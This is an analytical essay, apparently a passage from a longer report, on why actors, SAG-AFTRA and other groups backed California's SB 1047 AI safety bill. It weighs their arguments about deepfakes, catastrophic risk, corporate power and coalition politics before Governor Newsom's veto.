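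He was wrong about jobs if he meant that the bill would protect them. The phrase "massive economic damages" could have misled him, since it might seem to include mass unemployment. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it when they wrote that the bill would stop companies from using a model only in extreme cases, where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or such damages. But lawful layoffs, however large, fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm. The definition's catch-all category for other grave harms to public safety left a little room for argument, though it is hard to imagine an attorney general using it against employers.

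He was also wrong about deepfakes, with one far-fetched exception. If a criminal had used a covered model to clone an engineer's voice, gained access to a power grid's control system with it, and caused $500 million of damage, this could have counted as a critical harm, but only because of the attack on the grid. A fake nude image or an unauthorized advertisement would never have counted, whichever model produced it.

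Ruffalo may deserve a more generous reading, since he listed three things AI can do without explicitly saying that the bill would prevent each of them. In his statement to the Los Angeles Times that week, he asked only for "a modicum of oversight" and basic guardrails before any harm occurred, which is a fair summary of SB 1047. His mistake, if it was one, also suggests that he wasn't reading from a script. The sponsors described the bill in terms of cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime, and had no reason to bring up deepfakes when Newsom had just signed laws against them.

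Other supporters described the bill more accurately. Gordon-Levitt suggested that Silicon Valley should give up "Move fast and break things" and move as fast as it could without breaking anything. The bill roughly matched that idea, because it set no upper limit on the size of models and required no license to build one. Astin was nearly right as well. The bill covered more than language models, since its thresholds were based on computing power and cost, whatever the model did. But his point about computer clusters was good, and few other supporters made it. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' models.

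The press introduced an error of its own by linking the bill to deepfakes. Crimmins's article ran under the claim that the bill "would further limit deepfakes", and she wrote that it would allow independent investigations of AI products "to prohibit deepfakes". The bill did provide for outside audits, but the auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its safety obligations, none of which concerned deepfakes. A week earlier, Fortune had contrasted the new deepfake laws with a bill about biological attacks and huge crimes.

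Crimmins wrote that California already required AI developers to "develop a coordinated plan" to combat deepfakes, probably because she misread the summary at the top of SB 1047. There, those words describe an existing duty of the state's Secretary of Government Operations, who had to study whether the state could set standards for tracing where digital content comes from and evaluate the effects of deepfakes. Developers had no such duty, and SB 1047 did not add one. Another copy of the article, which The Daily Dot dates to September 25, keeps the sentence about the coordinated plan but omits the words "to prohibit deepfakes," so an editor probably caught part of the mistake.

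## From deepfakes to catastrophe: the argument from experience

SAG-AFTRA's leaders supported SB 1047 partly because of what AI had already done to their members, though they knew the bill would not protect anybody's voice or face. After the veto, Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, told Variety that the union had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". He liked that the bill targeted only "incredibly powerful expensive systems", and asked why the state should not build in some basic safety protocols at that stage.

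Jason George, the *Grey's Anatomy* actor on the union's national board, had been on its negotiating team in the 2023 strike. He told The Verge that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine". He said they had become acutely aware of how much AI would change things, and he thought this was why the union's members were so vocal. He added that he was not afraid of AI and just wanted guardrails on it.

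Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt, two actors without union office, made the longest version of this argument. In their Time essay, *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, they wrote that actors had recently had "a crash course" in the downsides of AI because it was threatening their livelihoods.

None of them set the argument out step by step. Pieced together from what they said, it goes roughly like this:

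1. AI harmed performers before it harmed most other people.
2. It could do so because the law lagged behind the technology.
3. More powerful models threaten much larger harms.
4. Lawmakers should therefore write the rules for those models before the harm happens.

Performers could speak from experience about how AI had harmed them and, to some extent, about the state of the law, but they knew no more than anyone else about what future models would do.

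### Early harm and late rules

Performers were among the early victims of deepfakes. Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing 'Deep Fake' Videos* (2019) reported the union's statement that many of the people in sexually explicit deepfakes were its members. In 2024, Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice after she had refused to license it, as KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento* (2025) notes. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. But much of what members feared in the 2023 strike, such as the endless reuse of body scans, had not yet happened.

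The claim about the law is harder to defend. The 2019 article was about AB 602, a California bill against people and companies that made or distributed sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown. David White, then the union's national executive director, urged Newsom to sign it, which he did a few weeks later. The word "deepfake" was less than two years old, so California had acted quickly. Yet the abuse continued under the law the union had asked for. In September 2024, SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist wrote to Newsom citing fake nude and pornographic images of members.

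A victim suing under a law like AB 602 has to find out who made the video, and that person may be anonymous or live abroad. Even if she wins, the video has usually spread by then. Other states had their own rules or none, and Congress did not make it a crime to publish such images until 2025. The lag was plainer with digital replicas of actors, who had to strike to get a consent rule from the studios. The state laws on replicas came a year later.

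The second step therefore needs some correction, because the law sometimes came late and sometimes came on time but reached only the person who misused the tool, after the damage. This account is less tidy than Bennett's, but it would have served the bill's supporters better because it bears directly on their opponents' proposal. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business and policy groups argued that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models instead of their development, and that lawmakers could deal with any misuse by holding "bad actors directly responsible". Google, Meta and OpenAI objected along similar lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). AB 602 was the kind of law these opponents preferred, and performers had already lived under it.

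Their experience doesn't refute the opponents. Nobody seems to have measured how many fakes AB 602 deterred, and sexual deepfakes are unusually hard to deter because so many people can make them with free software. SB 1047 would not have covered that software either. Still, this is the only point in the dispute on which an actor might know more than a policy analyst, and neither Bennett nor George raised it in his published remarks.

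### What a fake image says about a weapon

The argument from deepfakes to catastrophe can mean that the harms are alike or that lawmakers were about to repeat a mistake. The first claim is weak.

A fake nude image is itself the harm, and its maker needs only somewhere to post it. A chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen has not hurt anyone yet. Its user still needs the organism, the equipment, the laboratory skill and a way to spread the result, and may be able to get the same explanation from a library. SB 1047's drafters allowed for this. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) explained in their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that a developer would not have been responsible if a search engine or a weaker model could have enabled the same harm.

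Deepfakes and the warnings about biological weapons both involve software that lowers the skill a person needs to do harm. Putting an actress's face convincingly into a scene once took a visual effects team, but by 2018 a hobbyist could do it at home. What happened to performers supports the modest conclusion that when a skill barrier falls, some of the people it held back will use their new ability to hurt others. But several other barriers to biological weapons remain, and far fewer people want to start an epidemic than want to see a fake nude of a film star. Deepfakes are therefore very weak evidence of how likely a biological attack is.

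George's canary comparison has a similar problem, because it works best for job losses, which SB 1047 did nothing about. Miners could rely on the bird because the gas that killed it would have killed them next. Likewise, software that replaces a voice actor may soon replace a call-center worker, and George was talking about how much AI would change in general. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt also wrote that entertainment was one of the first industries to feel the effects and would not be the last. When they moved on from job losses to what they called "even more alarming" risks, they stopped citing their own experience and quoted experts, which suggests that they recognized its limits.

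### The mistake that lawmakers might repeat

On the other reading, the argument is that governments tend to let companies release a powerful product, wait until the harm is obvious, and then find that they can't easily undo it. This argument doesn't depend on a fake image resembling a pathogen. Valerie McGinty, the founder of Fund Her, made it to The Verge, using the harm that social media had done to children as her example. If Newsom signed the bill, she wrote, "We won't be stuck playing catch up again". The National Organization for Women drew the same parallel in its letter. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt instead used the example of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans and packaging, and said that the chemical industry had defeated regulation by pointing to the economic benefits.

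Advocates kept making this argument after SB 1047 failed. A year later, Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, joined other groups in a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 53. The letter began with policymakers' failure to foresee the effects of social media.

This argument is stronger than the one from similar harms, but actors are no better placed to make it than anyone who has watched a teenager use a phone. What happened to performers is one more example in its support.

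The list is also selective. People remember the products that governments regulated too late and forget the alarms that came to nothing. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments for several months because residents feared new diseases. The diseases never appeared, and the federal government relaxed its own rules within a few years. (Supporters of early rules could also claim this case, since the delay was short and the science recovered easily.)

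Another weakness of early rules is that nobody yet knows what they should contain. AB 602 could describe what it prohibited because people had seen it, whereas SB 1047 dealt with models that did not exist. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* that the bill's safety protocols "lack consensus among experts". Russell and his colleagues, however, wrote that the bill did not prescribe particular tests and only required reasonable care in light of evolving standards. That would have kept the rules from going out of date, but a developer could not have known in advance exactly what a court would accept as reasonable.

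Early rules are still attractive because some harms cannot be undone. An actress can sue over a fake video and may get it taken down, but nobody can compensate a city for an epidemic. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt compared SB 1047 to a seat belt, which drivers wear although they rarely crash. The comparison is a little generous, because legislators had decades of crash statistics when they made seat belts compulsory, while in 2024 experts could only guess at the equivalent figures for AI.

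Bennett's remark about expensive systems matters most here, and it has nothing to do with deepfakes. If a law applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, then a mistaken law mostly burdens a few rich companies with some testing and paperwork. People can reasonably accept that burden without being very sure of the danger. Bennett overstated the case when he said that these systems "have the capability to cause a mass critical problem". The bill's threshold measured computing power and cost, and developers would have had to test whether their models had that capability.

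Opponents denied that the bill would burden developers only lightly. The R Street Institute and its allies predicted "burdensome compliance costs" and broad uncertainty about which models the bill covered. Russell and his colleagues conceded that liability might make some developers think harder before releasing a model for anyone to download, but saw nothing wrong with that. Many open-source developers opposed the bill mainly because of this possible effect on releases.

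### What the AI company employees said

The artists had to rely on others for the claim that more powerful models threaten larger harms, and they took it mainly from AI industry employees. The artists' open letter cited the employees' September 9 statement, which Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt also quoted in Time.

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reports the employees' two main claims. They warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", a warning the artists repeated, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. They did not estimate how likely a disaster was, and the passages that the press and the artists quoted contain no test results.

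Axios reported about 120 signers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard breakdown showing that 37 worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The best-known signers included Geoffrey Hinton; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees who had publicly criticized the company.

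Actors and other lay readers can learn something from a list like this without understanding the technology. People rarely contradict their employer in public without good reason, so the 37 signatures are stronger evidence than 37 from a company that favored the bill would be. Anthropic had already told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, so its employees risked much less by signing. Some people signed anonymously, which also lowered their risk.

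The signers' best-supported claim was that testing was feasible, since AI companies were already doing it. Most of them were not experts on biological weapons. Whether a chatbot's advice would help a terrorist depends on what goes wrong in laboratories, and a software engineer knows little about that without seeing the results of the company's tests. OpenAI also had well over a thousand employees, so 15 signatures are too few to show what most of them thought.

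Insiders can also report how their companies behave. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Kokotajlo said that OpenAI should not be trusted to follow its own procedures when money and reputation were at stake. Like an actor's account of a studio, this is testimony from experience. It helps show why a law might be better than voluntary promises, but it is not evidence about whether a model can help build a weapon.

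Adding the endorsements together can also overstate how much independent support they represent. Hinton signed the employees' statement as a former Google researcher and the academics' letter as a professor. He had also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt quoted next to the employees' statement as further evidence. They did not mention that it came from the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was a sponsor of SB 1047.

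### What expert disagreement does to the argument

Other experts opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. The Verge had to correct an article that had listed LeCun as a supporter. The American Enterprise Institute's critic fairly described the premise that advanced models would be dangerous as "highly contested".

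R Street Institute and its allies went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical". As of August 2024, nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, but the warning was about what "may soon" happen. R Street and its allies also cited research which, they said, showed that language models cannot learn new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is correct, it applies to a model that slips out of human control, not to a person who asks a model for help with a weapon, which was the first danger listed in the bill's definition of critical harm.

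How much expert disagreement weakens the artists' case depends on how much they claimed. In their open letter they wrote that "many" leading engineers and academics were worried, which was true. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote that the "preponderance" of the field's leading engineers, academics and policymakers had given dire warnings. They cited no survey, and a petition doesn't show what people who didn't sign it believe. Russell and his colleagues were more careful. They acknowledged "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address" and claimed only "a chance" of increasingly dangerous systems within a few years.

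In Bennett's version of the argument, the precautions are cheap, so even a chance of catastrophe justifies them. But that chance doesn't support Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt's suggestion that Newsom was defying the science when he separated demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones.

George compared Hinton with J. Robert Oppenheimer. Both men warned the public about something they had helped to create, which is a good reason to listen to them. But when Oppenheimer argued against building the hydrogen bomb in 1949, atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, and nobody doubted that nuclear weapons worked. Hinton was warning about a danger that some of his most distinguished colleagues did not believe in.

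The employees' side of the argument has since gained a lot of support inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, had asked the federal government to help build the tools for a slowdown in AI development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Olah and Leike signed again, and so did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The request was about the pace of AI development, so it does not settle whether the 2024 signers were right about biological weapons, but it does make them hard to dismiss as a fringe.

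### Members' present troubles

A voice actor losing work in 2024 might have wondered why her union was writing to the governor about pandemics, since SB 1047 would not have brought her any work. Fei-Fei Li had made a broader version of this complaint in August, when she criticized the bill for not addressing deepfakes.

The union could accurately reply that it had backed both kinds of bill. On July 2, 2024, the day the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047, Jodi Long, the president of the union's Los Angeles local, testified for AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee. She said that without the bill, performers might end up after death as "someone else's unpaid digital puppet". The committee approved it by 11 votes to 0, according to SAG-AFTRA. The union was a sponsor of AB 1836 and AB 2602, and it turned to SB 1047 only after the Legislature had passed both. It probably could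 not have won much else for its members in the hours it spent on a letter, a post on X and some interviews.

Performers still had problems with AI after the two replica laws passed, and the union kept working on them. In October 2025 it attacked OpenAI over Sora 2, a video app that initially required rights holders to opt out if they did not want their material used. "Opt-out isn't consent", the union said in a memo that appears in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*. Two months later George testified at a legislative hearing on AI and copyright. He told the newsletter Decoded that he expected all voice artists to be "in trouble" within three to five years. He and dozens of other creative workers at the hearing supported a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sponsored by SAG-AFTRA, that would make AI companies disclose more about the copyrighted work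 in their training data.

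## Corporate power: shared concern or convenience

Many SB 1047 campaigners talked about the companies that build AI as well as risks involving pathogens and power grids. Adam McKay, who signed the artists' open letter, told The Verge that "massive for-profit tech companies" were deploying advanced AI with very little government oversight. He called on Newsom to show that he "won't cave to Big Tech".

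People who disagree about what AI will do can share a complaint about corporate power, which may explain why actors, unions and AI safety researchers ended up on the same side. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes an "unlikely coalition" of activists, scientists, AI workers, actors and unions losing to the tech billionaires. But the coalition's members meant different things by the power of AI.

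### Three meanings of "AI power"

A model is powerful if it can do a lot, such as help someone write malware or culture a pathogen. A company is powerful if it dominates a market or can get its way with a governor. An employer has power over workers if it can scan them, monitor them or replace them with software. These kinds of power don't always occur together. A nonprofit laboratory could build a dangerous model without dominating any market, and a studio can replace extras with software far too small for SB 1047 to cover.

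The bill dealt mainly with what models could do. When its sponsors commented on the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund kept to that subject, warning that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" without mentioning the companies. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" and its profits. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, raised both concerns in The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*. He said the tech giants were building "the most powerful tools in human history" and resisting simple measures to prevent catastrophe.

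SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist and its general counsel talked about the disasters models might cause and what AI had done to members, while individual officers brought up the companies. Joely Fisher asked Newsom to sign the bill "for humanity and his legacy" and added that "putting guardrails on Big Tech won't stifle innovation".

The unions' usual concern was corporate power over workers, but supporters of SB 1047 rarely mentioned it. SAG-AFTRA had struck over it in 2023, and the California Federation of Labor Unions was campaigning in 2024 to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. SB 1047 would have changed nothing for the employers in those disputes, which were film studios and trucking companies.

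A single company sometimes holds all three kinds of power. Amazon makes films and bargains with SAG-AFTRA through the studios' alliance. It also rents out computing clusters of the kind SB 1047 would have regulated, and by 2024 it had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. A union could have used Amazon to make a good case for the bill, but SAG-AFTRA's officers do not seem to have done so.

### The argument from corporate power

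Jason George gave the fullest version of the argument by anyone in the union. In the last two weeks before Newsom's deadline, he and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, wrote an op-ed, *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety*. They argued that a handful of companies were raising the risk of serious harm "without our society's consent". The companies had promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to test their models and add safeguards. Yet they resisted a bill that would have held them to much of what they had promised, and some threatened to leave California. George and Revanur concluded that the state should make the promises binding.

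Nathan Robinson, a socialist magazine editor, gave the economic reason in Current Affairs' *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer*. Companies that want quick returns may build tools that cause widespread harm while other people bear the costs. Economists call such costs externalities, and pollution is the textbook case. The usual remedy is to make the company pay, as SB 1047's liability rules would have done. According to Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), this was why much of the industry opposed the bill.

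The corporate power argument for SB 1047 can hold even if the companies mean well. A company that spends months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful company has some reason to want a rule that binds its competitors. But the argument depends on the models being dangerous. SB 1047 covered hardly any risk other than catastrophe, and if no model can help cause one, the companies are not imposing that risk on anybody. Distrust of the companies could explain why promises were not enough, but it was not evidence about the models.

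As evidence, George and Revanur noted that OpenAI had just released a system it rated a "medium" risk for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its previous one. This was more concrete than anything in the artists' open letter. But "medium" was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release. The company had concluded that the system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to make one.

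It is harder to tell whether Adam Conover shared the bill's concerns. He backed it despite dismissing much of the talk of a robot uprising as marketing. He accused the billionaires who ran the industry of doing too little to prevent "real risks", but did not say which ones. He may have meant risks the bill covered, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, or he may have meant job losses or misinformation, which it did not address.

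A skeptic like Conover could also have reasoned from the companies' own warnings. Wiener pointed out that the developers acknowledged the risks. If they were exaggerating to make their products sound impressive, safety tests would find little and be a small burden, and if they were telling the truth, the public needed the tests. This reasoning works even for people who think catastrophe is unlikely, so it may be the best common ground between Conover and the Center for AI Safety. Nobody in the campaign seems to have made quite this argument.

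Some opponents claimed that the big AI companies secretly wanted the bill because it would burden smaller rivals. Scott Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had opposed it, which is good evidence against the claim. The bill might still have brought some big companies more customers, because many startups build on models that Meta gives away. If the threat of liability had led Meta to stop, those startups would have had to rent models from companies like OpenAI and Google.

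The final bill also did little about market power directly. Wiener had already removed the rule on fair access to computing clusters, and CalCompute, the public cluster, still had no funding. The bill still required companies to be careful, which would limit how they used their power but not reduce it.

The complaint was also about the companies' political influence. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, called that week's decisions on technology bills "a huge opportunity to put a check on corporate tech power" and accused Newsom of listening to Meta, Google and OpenAI. Eight congressional Democrats had signed a letter asking for a veto. An article in The Guardian calculated that the industry had given the first three signers, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, more than $4 million over the years, almost $1 million of it from Google.

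These totals count money from employees and political committees, because federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many constituents work in technology, and they might have opposed the bill without the donations. The industry also lobbied the California Legislature, which still passed the bill by wide margins.

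### Four explanations of the alliance

Each of the following explanations has some evidence behind it, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Who should have joined | When, and in what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concern about company power | Unions and campaigners who already fight large companies, and none of the AI companies | Early, with complaints about the companies in their own words |
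| Self-interest | Unions that expect the bill to lead to laws they want more | When support costs little, with the bill described as a step |
| Party and industry rivalry | Democrats and Hollywood, against a technology elite moving to the right | During the election campaign, with billionaires as the target |
| Recruitment by the sponsors | Whoever the sponsors could reach | When the campaign needed names, often in similar words |

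Recruitment differs from the others because it explains how people came to be asked. They still needed a reason to say yes.

### Musk, Anthropic and the Democrats

Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 complicates the view that the alliance rested on distrust of corporate power. Musk, one of the employers least popular with unions, announced his support on August 26, 2024, describing the decision as a tough call. Less than two weeks earlier, the United Auto Workers had filed federal labor charges against him and Donald Trump over a public conversation about firing strikers.

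Musk had worried publicly about AI for years. He also owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor, and was suing OpenAI at the time. Alexander suspected that much of the credit for Musk's support belonged to Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI on safety. Concern about the technology, rivalry with OpenAI and recruitment by Hendrycks can each explain Musk's support, but a wish to restrain corporations can't. His support therefore shows that concern about corporate power did not unite the whole coalition. It is little evidence of what moved the unions, because they and Musk never had to agree on anything beyond the bill.

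Anthropic's position raises a similar problem, since the bill would probably have covered the company itself. The Verge reported that its qualified approval followed amendments made in response to its complaints. Anthropic had wanted the state to enforce less before any harm occurred, and the final limits on civil penalties partly met that aim. SAG-AFTRA endorsed this weaker version and is not known to have objected to the changes. The sponsors also cited Anthropic's view that the bill was good on balance, in the same release in which Olle blamed the industry for the bill's defeat. Campaigners routinely cite a company's approval because it helps persuade a governor who worries about business. Still, it means the sponsors were not campaigning against AI companies as such.

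Party allegiance explains these cases least well. Lovely saw the celebrity support as a sign of a "growing rift" between the elites of Hollywood and Silicon Valley, since several technology billionaires had moved to the right while the biggest stars endorsed Kamala Harris. Government Technology described many signers of the open letter as vocal Democrats. The rift was real, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm led the fight against the bill, supported Trump.

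But Musk, who also supported Trump, was on the actors' side. Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, as did London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco. Alexander's list of influential opponents included Ron Conway, one of Newsom's biggest donors, and Reid Hoffman, a major donor to Harris. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely concluded from the congressional letter that Democrats would probably have blocked a binding federal AI safety law as well.

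Silicon Valley money was on both sides as well. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, funded the Center for AI Safety. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, had helped start the network to which Economic Security California Action belongs. Rivalry between Hollywood and the technology industry probably sharpened the signers' language about billionaires, but it can't explain who supported or opposed the bill.

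### The silent unions and the late letter

Concern about corporate power alone can't explain why SAG-AFTRA joined the fight over SB 1047 when other Hollywood unions did not. The Writers Guild's western branch had long pressed for tougher antitrust enforcement, and in 2023 it published a report warning that Disney, Amazon and Netflix were becoming the new gatekeepers of the media. Yet the Guild stayed out, as did the directors' and film crews' unions. Party loyalty can't explain the difference either, because these unions have much the same politics as SAG-AFTRA.

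Self-interest is a slightly better explanation for why the other unions did not write to the governor. They were backing a federal bill on training data, which mattered more to writers than a bill about weapons. But a letter takes little effort, and SAG-AFTRA also had bills it cared about more, so self-interest does not fully explain why it sent one and the others did not.

SAG-AFTRA most likely supported the bill because somebody asked it to and it had members who wanted to say yes. Encode Justice already knew at least one of them. Its news page lists a conversation with Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed AI 2030, the group's appeal to world leaders to set AI safeguards by 2030. SAG-AFTRA also had far more famous members than the other unions, which made it the most useful one to ask. But the sponsors may also have asked the Writers Guild and been refused, in which case the unions' priorities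 would explain the difference in their support.

SAG-AFTRA's entry in September also fits the idea that the bill's sponsors recruited it. While the bill was in committee, the sponsors needed legislators' votes, and letters from labs, researchers and advocacy groups helped win them. Once the bill reached Newsom, they needed supporters whom he knew and newspapers would quote. Support from an actors' union was also a good answer to opponents, who had spent the summer describing the bill as the project of a small movement. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of its supporters with "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism.

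The late date fits self-interest just as well, since the union's own bills had passed the Legislature by then, and so does its lobbyist's phrase about a first step. Alexander, more harshly, thought the letter made SAG-AFTRA sound willing to back almost any law against AI, however remote from its concerns. The union's record doesn't support this, since its 2024 list of AI bills kept mostly to performers' concerns. California passed more than 40 AI bills that year, so a union willing to back anything against AI would have found many more to endorse.

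One better sign that SAG-AFTRA was ready to take on the technology companies is that it had backed one of two California proposals to make platforms such as Google and Meta pay for local journalism. Newsom helped replace the proposals with a voluntary deal in August. The union represents broadcast journalists, so its support was partly about jobs, but its leaders had just lost a fight with some of the companies now opposing SB 1047.

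Of the other groups that joined in September, the National Organization for Women expressed a shared concern most clearly. Its president, Christian Nunes, told Lovely that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Like SAG-AFTRA, she had previously backed laws against deepfakes.

### The sponsor from economic policy

Economic Security California Action is the strongest evidence that corporate power was a real concern within the alliance. The group had little history with catastrophic risk, but it was involved from the start and brought CalCompute with it. Alexander's sources, all supporters of the bill, told him the group came up with the idea so that academics and others could train useful models without depending on venture capital. He added that "someone made some kind of deal" and the two wish lists became a single bill.

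If that account is right, people worried about capable models and people worried about powerful companies had joined forces by bargaining over the bill's text before any union appeared. Each side got something it wanted without having to adopt the other's reasons. Economic Security California Action's response to the veto shows its priorities. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) has "Big Tech" in its full headline and puts public access to CalCompute next to the safety rules, while Calvin mentioned neither Big Tech nor CalCompute.

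A group can be sincerely concerned about corporate power and also bargain for its own interests, so the unions' support could reflect both. SEIU, which cared about public services, could also have had a reason to support CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster. Of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action did the work that usually overlapped most with the unions' own, but it is unknown whether it brought SEIU or any other union to the bill.

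### How the organizers describe it

In a May 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, Revanur said her side had done a lot of work "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and coordinating their letters of support. She had a reason to claim credit, since the interviewer had just asked whether Encode's advocacy had made any difference.

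However, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball had also credited Encode Justice with bringing in the SAG-AFTRA members, and he meant it as a criticism. The recruitment almost certainly took place, since both an organizer who wants credit for it and an opponent who wants to belittle the result say it did. They disagree about what it proves. Ball thought the recruits simply liked anything that "hurts AI".

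Revanur described a more respectful method, in which Encode now looks for groups that already have a view on an issue and lets them speak for themselves. She said she doesn't want to "play up support that might not actually be there". Qureshi (2026), who interviewed her, summarized the strategy as uniting groups that already have a stake in AI policy. She was describing Encode's recent work, and her account may make the hurried campaign of September 2024 look better than it was, since the sponsors were then offering draft scripts to strangers.

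She also said that it is much easier to rally people with different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. She was talking about later fights in Congress, but this applies to SB 1047 too. The unions and actors had to support a long bill about testing and liability, most of which did not concern them. The sponsors made this easier by giving them a common opponent. Their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, began with a description of the pressure Newsom faced from "Big Tech", listed Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI as examples, and linked to an article asking whether he would "cave to billionaire pressure". About a week later, McKay used almost the same words.

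He may have picked them up from the campaign, or he may equally have thought of them himself, as people have long accused politicians of caving to rich donors. George's op-ed raises the same doubt, because a sponsor's founder co-wrote it. Nearly everyone who spoke for the bill in September used the language of corporate power, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them believed beforehand. Nunes's interview is stronger evidence because, like Conover's video, it contains things that a campaign for this bill had no need to suggest.

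### Suspicion of catastrophic-risk politics

Some of the people who had worked longest on corporate power in AI distrusted the politics behind bills like SB 1047. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of hypothetical risks ignored existing harms, including worker exploitation, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules on transparency and labor practices. Others on the left went further and accused people who warned about extinction of advertising the companies' products. Conover's remark about marketing follows this line of criticism.

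SB 1047 partly answered the criticism that warnings about AI catastrophe serve the AI companies, since the people giving the warnings wrote a liability bill and most of the largest companies tried to defeat it. Alexander thought this had changed some socialists' minds. In his view, they had sincerely believed that AI safety advocates were "tech company stooges", and the fight showed them that the advocates might at least be allies of convenience.

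Alexander's evidence for a change on the left is weaker than it looks. He quoted two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs. Lovely wrote the Jacobin article, which described the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", and Alexander acknowledged that Lovely is an effective altruist as well as a socialist. Lovely also broke the news of SAG-AFTRA's letter, and Robinson's article in Current Affairs drew on his work. Robinson had changed his mind about AI, but he gave a different reason, that he had used the technology and found it much more capable than he expected.

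The bill itself did not address the other part of the criticism, that catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. The session as a whole offers some reassurance. By Newsom's count he signed 17 other AI bills, including ones on performers' replicas and training data, and the long argument over SB 1047 did not stop them. But SB 1047 did not cover the unions' concerns about power at work, and its supporters knew it. After the veto Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a larger bill that would add rules on "union concerns, actor concerns" and several other matters.

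Ball urged AI safety advocates not to ally with labor. He thought their movement was at heart optimistic about technology, and that an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation would turn it into one more left-wing cause. Alexander replied that coalition politics does not require perfect agreement, and that his side should take whichever deal was better. Ball, Alexander and Wiblin all wrote as if AI safety advocates had yet to decide on an alliance with labor, although five unions had already endorsed SB 1047.

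## Newsom's decision and what the support achieved

After the Legislature passed SB 1047, Newsom alone would decide whether it became law. Lawmakers can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that, and the Legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. The actors had to persuade Newsom, who knew many of them personally and knew their opponents at least as well.

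### Newsom's friends in both industries

Several signers of the open letter had helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. The Verge named Mark Hamill, Alyssa Milano, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams, who also gave $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside the governor, and he had inducted Ava DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame.

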